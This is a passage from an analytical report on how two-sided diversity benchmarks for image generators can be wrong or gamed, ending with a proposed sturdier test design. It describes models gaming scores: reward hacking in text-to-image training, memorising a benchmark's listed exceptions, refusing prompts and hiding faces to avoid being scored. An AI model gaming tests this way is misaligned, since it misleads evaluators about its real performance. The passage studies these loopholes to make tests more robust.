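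Google has a particular reason to publish such results after Gemini's errors in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February model card for Nano Banana 2, has no figures on demographic spread or wrong diversity. It reports human ratings of picture quality, editing and the factual accuracy of infographics. The only diversity it mentions measuring is in the style of "non-natural images". Google recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes" but also lists factuality among the model's limitations. The infographic ratings are little evidence of whether the right people appear in a historical scene. Google DeepMind writes elsewhere that it evaluates representation, so relevant results may exist.

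The newest image generator in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's public list of its model cards, is Nano Banana 2.1, whose card is dated 6 October 2026. According to Clubic's French news report *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, the card includes ratings for infographics and for keeping several characters consistent, and lists problems with small text. The report doesn't mention demographics, though a short news story could easily omit them. It also says that all the scores Google cites come from Google's own evaluations, and that no independent test was available at launch.

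An independent two-sided test wouldn't cost much. DivBench requires 6,000 pictures, which would cost about $200 to generate with Nano Banana 2.1 at the price Clubic gives of $0.0336 per standard picture. Labelling them would cost extra.

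## How a two-sided test can itself be wrong or gamed

Once a benchmark includes fixed prompts, a model can no longer get full marks by randomising everyone's gender. But Goodhart's law still applies. A developer who optimises for a two-sided score has a reason to exploit any weakness in the test, such as the way it combines the two errors, a mistake in the answer key, an unreliable classifier or a short list of prompts.

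### What a pooled score rewards

Suppose a test averages the scores from 80 open prompts and 20 fixed ones into a single published score. The three hypothetical models from earlier would score as follows.

| Model | Entropy on 80 open prompts | Accuracy on 20 fixed prompts | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: random on every prompt | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| B: random on open prompts only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
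| C: 90/10 on open prompts | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

Model B correctly comes first, but Model A still beats Model C by a wide margin. A developer who starts with C gains 0.32 by randomising everything, and only another 0.10 by training the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Using equal numbers of open and fixed prompts hardly helps, since A still leads C by 0.75 to 0.73. Changing one open prompt from a 9:1 split to an even split adds slightly more to the total than giving one fixed prompt an even split takes away. DivBench's F1 score allows a similar trade-off, which is how Firefly came first despite making the most over-diversification errors.

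Publishing the two numbers separately lets readers see when a model has improved on one by getting worse on the other, which an average can hide. However, a company can then advertise its better number and leave out the other.

A stricter option is to set an accuracy floor, for example by comparing models on spread only if they get at least 95% of fixed prompts right. Model A then fails however high its entropy is. But developers have no reason to exceed the floor, so one whose model scores 99% could give up four points of accuracy for more spread. An average above the floor can also hide complete failures on individual prompts. A model that always gets 18 fixed prompts right but does no better than a coin toss on the other two still averages 95%. Each prompt should therefore have its own minimum too.

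### Prompts with disputed answers

A two-sided test can give wrong scores if its labels are wrong. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that DivBench's labels are one categorisation among many valid ones, and some entries in their published list are questionable. "Olympic medal winner" is among the 20 items that fix race, which is probably a mistake, since athletes of every race have won medals. So is "suffragette", although Sophia Duleep Singh, a daughter of the last maharaja of the Sikh Empire, was a prominent suffragette in Britain. "Sumo wrestler" is an open item, so a model that draws only men loses recall, even though professional sumo excludes women. One wrong label among 60 items would lower an otherwise perfect model's precision by only a point or two, but several could change a ranking.

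Other labels are hard to settle even when people agree on most of the facts. Some women call themselves Catholic priests after ordinations that the Church doesn't recognise, and somebody illustrating an article about them would want a picture of a woman. Nearly all samurai were Japanese, but historians disagree about whether Yasuke, an African man who served the warlord Oda Nobunaga in the 1580s, was one. One Black samurai in a hundred pictures is therefore not clearly wrong, though thirty would be. "Medieval European peasant" covers a continent and about a thousand years, and nobody has a list of the people it describes.

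With a binary label, one image of a non-Japanese samurai counts the same as thirty. A graded label could set a tolerated share for each prompt, such as zero for female popes and a few per cent for non-Japanese samurai. But the historical evidence is often too thin to support a particular number.

Raters could provide the grades instead. If 19 out of 20 raters say a woman would be wrong for "a pope", the penalty for that error could be 0.95 of a point. If nine of the 20 object to a man for "a witch", it could be 0.45. Raters are good judges of what a prompt normally means, but they may not know the history, and they may mistake a stereotype for a rule. Some might object to any Roman legionary who isn't White, although the Roman army recruited on three continents. It is safer to use documents for the facts and raters for the meaning of the prompt.

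Binary labels remain the best basis for a minimum standard, because anyone can check them. Testers should use them only where sources and raters nearly all agree, and publish the results for disputed prompts without a pass mark. Each label also needs a date, since a prompt like "President of the United States" determines gender only until a woman wins the presidency.

A user may also want something historically inaccurate, such as "a female pope" or "the Founding Fathers as Black women". OpenAI left such requests out of its test for ahistorical people. It would be better to include them as a separate type, scored by whether the image matches the user's words, because they can reveal crude fixes such as hard-coding "pope" as male. A model with that fix will do well on "a pope" but fail on "a female pope".

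The correct answer is less clear for fictional prompts. In a fantasy novel, historical fact doesn't determine who can be a Viking, though "actress" still refers to a woman. Vague fictional prompts therefore belong with the disputed ones. When a developer adds a hidden instruction to the prompt, like those that Wan and colleagues tested, the answer key should be based only on what the user typed.

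### How labelling errors look like diversity

Labelling errors affect open and fixed prompts differently. If a classifier mistakes men for women as often as women for men, an evenly split set of doctors still looks even. But in a set of popes who are all men, every mistake counts a man as a woman. Errors can therefore make a model look over-diversified on fixed prompts and hide some of its skew on open ones.

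Huang and colleagues tested two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on 25 pictures from each of four image generators, taking the majority label from three annotators as correct. They report an "accuracy" of 1.87% on gender and 19.63% on race for FairFace, and 20.56% and 38.32% for DeepFace. These are almost certainly error rates, because the researchers say they chose FairFace for its lower error. The figures correspond to 2, 21, 22 and 41 mistakes on 107 faces, a sample so small that FairFace's error rate on race could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 28%.

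The table below shows how such errors would affect the measured entropy of a large set of pictures in which everyone belongs to the same group, so the true entropy is zero. The rows for race assume four races, with the errors spread evenly over the other three.

| Classifier and attribute | Error rate | Apparent shares | Apparent entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 2% | 98% and 2% | 0.14 |
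| DeepFace, gender | 21% | 79% and 21% | 0.74 |
| FairFace, race | 20% | 80%, and about 7% for each of three others | 0.52 |
| DeepFace, race | 38% | 62%, and about 13% for each of three others | 0.78 |

Because FairFace misclassifies some White faces, a model that drew only White people would get about half the maximum score for racial diversity. Even if FairFace assigned all the misclassified faces to a single other race, the apparent entropy would still be 0.36. In a group portrait of ten White people, the classifier would have an 89% chance of assigning at least one of them to another race. A test that required at least 95% accuracy on race would therefore fail even a model that never drew the wrong person.

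If the error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let $p$ be the true share of women, and let $f$ and $m$ be the shares of women and men that the classifier labels correctly. The measured share is then

$$\hat{p} = pf + (1-p)(1-m)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-m)}{f + m - 1}$$

If a classifier is right 79% of the time for both genders and labels 25% of the CEOs in a model's images as women, the true share is about 7%.

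*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) develops a correction based on this relationship and tests it on hand-labelled pictures, about 9,000 from each of two older face generators and 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. A classifier with about 97% accuracy got one gender's share wrong by 4.98% of its true value, and the correction reduced this error to 0.62%. When CLIP classified the Stable Diffusion pictures, the correction reduced the largest error from 9.14% to 0.05%. Errors of this size are too small to overturn the finding that nearly all of a model's programmers are men. But Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements smaller than the measurement error.

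The correction applies to shares, so it can't identify which pictures of a pope are mislabelled. For gender, people can check every picture that appears to break a fixed prompt. At FairFace's error rate, a classifier would wrongly flag about 20 of 1,000 correct pictures of men.

Human checks are less conclusive for race. In the tests for *EquiSteer*, two annotators independently labelled 600 pictures, a third of them for race. They disagreed with each other on race about as often as either disagreed with the best classifier. The annotators could mark a picture as uncertain. A two-sided test should offer the same option, since a generated face may be ambiguous.

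Classifiers can also become outdated as image generators improve. *EPIC* (2026) used GenEval, a benchmark for objects, colours, counts and positions, to test a method for making pictures follow complex prompts. GenEval's automatic evaluator marked 227 of the method's pictures as wrong, but GPT-5.5 marked 190 of those as correct. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, but a disagreement this large is a good reason to check a benchmark's classifier against human judgements before every new round of testing.

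### Asking people about one attribute at a time

Another option is to replace face classifiers with people who compare whole sets of pictures. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, found that the question has to name the attribute. They built pairs of sets for which they knew the right answer, showed raters the two sets side by side, and asked which was more diverse.

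| Question | Correct with sets of 4 | Correct with sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |

When raters had to count the variants in each set before answering, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%. Albuquerque and colleagues then used this version to compare five image generators, and the raters agreed closely with one another.

They studied attributes of food, nature and objects, such as the colour of apples, but suggest the method could measure demographic diversity without classifiers. A rater could count the skin tones in a set of images without deciding anyone's race. But a count, like OpenAI's heterogeneity measure, shows how many groups appear, not their shares. Nobody has shown that raters are as accurate, or agree as well, when they judge people, and the disagreement over race in the EquiSteer tests is a reason for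 doubt.

The more diverse set is also the wrong choice if the prompt is "a pope", so raters must also be asked whether everyone fits the request. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asked raters which picture was more diverse and, separately, which better matched the caption. However, its diversity question combined race and gender, and results from Albuquerque and colleagues suggest asking about each separately.

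### Learning the listed exceptions

DivBench has 40 fixed items, few enough for a developer to list in a table. A model could look up "pope", "nun" and the other 38 there, and randomise the people in all other prompts. It would get full marks on DivBench but might still put women in a picture of 19th-century cardinals.

This can happen even if a developer doesn't intend to cheat. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) found 7,000 near-copies of GenEval's prompt templates in a popular training set. Removing them lowered the GenEval score of a model fine-tuned on that set from 84.95 to 80.88. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base language models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked examples, some models' scores fell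 substantially and their ranking changed.

Gaps in a score do more harm when a model is trained on it directly. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score but makes the model worse at what the score is supposed to measure. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. One based on human preferences produced over-saturated colours and made the model worse at including the right objects. Rewards for including the right objects produced simpler scenes and lowered the scores for visual appeal. With every reward, the model drew distorted objects and duplicated limbs, because none reliably penalised them. In 202 pairs of one distorted and one undistorted picture, the human-preference reward scored the undistorted picture higher only 108 times, little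 better than chance.

Combining the preference reward with one for objects only partly solved the problem. Hong and colleagues then used about 200 examples to build a reward for undistorted pictures. When they added it to the human-preference reward, the realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the score for visual appeal fell from 0.61 to 0.55. As in the Pinterest study, adding a neglected quality to the reward improved that quality. But developers can still neglect any quality that a two-sided score omits.

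None of these rewards concerned demographics, and training with them wasn't entirely harmful. On that separate benchmark, the smaller Janus-Pro model scored higher after training with any of the rewards than before, even on realism. A model tuned on a two-sided test could similarly improve overall while learning some of the test's loopholes.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) tried two common safeguards against reward hacking. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour slowed reward hacking, but models with similar scores had similar faults with or without the penalty. Adding a second reward delayed the faults and made them less severe, but they could still dominate with enough training. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early. A developer who trains for demographic spread could stop as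 soon as accuracy falls on a separate set of fixed prompts.

Developers already run similar checks for other side effects. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked whether its diversity training made a model add people to pictures that shouldn't contain any. On 80 prompts for landscapes, food and other subjects without people, 1.6% of the trained model's pictures included a person, down from 2.2% before training. A check with 80 fixed prompts could use the same procedure.

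### Fresh prompts, real prompts and refusals

Keeping some prompts secret makes a lookup table less useful, but secret prompts become known over time. Testers can also keep writing new prompts, as *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) does to test picture quality and how well pictures match their prompts. Its results still depend on the automatic evaluator, though. New fixed prompts are harder to produce because each one needs a checked answer. A tester could apply DivBench's Wikidata check to randomly chosen offices and keep those with a complete list of holders, all of one gender.

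Real users' prompts cover situations that a researcher wouldn't think of, and they could also show how common fixed prompts are. Shen and colleagues used 19 real prompts, which is far too few for either purpose. A developer could sample several thousand, with users' permission and without personal details, and have people sort them into open, fixed and disputed.

A model can also avoid errors by refusing to draw. If it refuses half the historical prompts and gets the rest right, its accuracy is 100% when the test ignores refusals and 50% when the test counts them as failures. *OVERT* (2025) measures unnecessary refusals with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, and includes 1,785 unsafe ones so that a model can't do well by accepting everything. A demographic test needs only harmless prompts, including ones like "a white veterinarian with a dog".

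Pictures in which a classifier can't find a face create a similar loophole. Huang and colleagues excluded them, so a model could avoid being scored by drawing people from behind or in helmets. A tester should count these pictures and report them separately.

### A sturdier test set

The design below addresses most of these problems. The numbers are rough proposals, and nobody has tested the design as a whole.

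| Prompt type | Example | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "a surveyor", "a neighbour" | 120 | 50 | Shares within an agreed range |
| Fixed by wording | "a male nurse" | 80 | 20 | The attribute in the prompt |
| Fixed by a rule or history | "a cardinal in 1800" | 120 | 20 | The attribute in the sources |
| Counterfactual | "a female pope" | 40 | 20 | What the user typed |
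| Disputed | "a witch" | 40 | 20 | None; publish the shares |

This makes 400 prompts and 11,600 pictures, which would cost about $390 at the price Clubic gives for Nano Banana 2.1. Half the prompts of each type should be secret. Some should specify one attribute and leave another open, such as "a Black actuary".

For the answer key, two people should check each historical fact against independent sources and record the date. Twenty raters should then judge whether a different person would be wrong for the prompt, and any prompt on which fewer than 18 agree should move to the disputed group. Rating the 280 prompts that aren't open would take about 50 hours if each judgement took 32 seconds, the average for a comparison in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues.

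On open prompts, the accepted range for gender could run from the labour figure to an even split, so 50–87% women for nurses and 22–50% for surgeons. Any share inside the range would get full marks, so the test's designers wouldn't have to choose between the two references, and developers would have no reason to pursue an exactly even split. With 50 pictures, the range needs a margin of up to 14 points on each side to allow for chance. Prompts with no labour figure, such as "a neighbour", would use an even split with the same margin. Because racial labels are less reliable, the test should penalise only extreme results for race, such as one group making up more than 90% of the pictures after correction for classifier error.

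On fixed and counterfactual prompts, a model should get at least 95% of the pictures right for each type of prompt and at least 14 out of 20 right for every individual prompt. A model that was right half the time would fall below 14 on about 94% of prompts, while one that was right 95% of the time would do so on about one in 30,000. Refusals should count as failures, and people should check every picture that the classifier marks as wrong.

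Model A would fail on the fixed prompts. Model C would pass on nurses if 90% of the nurses it drew were women, but fail on jobs with a more even workforce. A model that had memorised the published exceptions would do much worse on the secret prompts than on the public ones.

The report for each model should give these results separately, with no overall score:

- the shares for every open prompt, and their distance from each reference
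- accuracy on each type of fixed prompt, with public and secret prompts apart
- refusals and pictures without a visible face
- the classifier's error rates on a hand-labelled sample of the same model's pictures
- all of these results with and without the developer's diversity intervention, if the developer can switch it off

The test should also report the shares for combinations of gender, race and age, because separate totals can hide a concentration in one group. A model that draws only White women and Black men, in equal numbers, has an even split on both gender and race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that the model SANA drew very young White women in more than 60% of its faces when the prompt gave no demographics.

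Secret prompts need replacing more often than public ones. To test a closed model, a tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, so the developer could have a copy of every prompt after one round.
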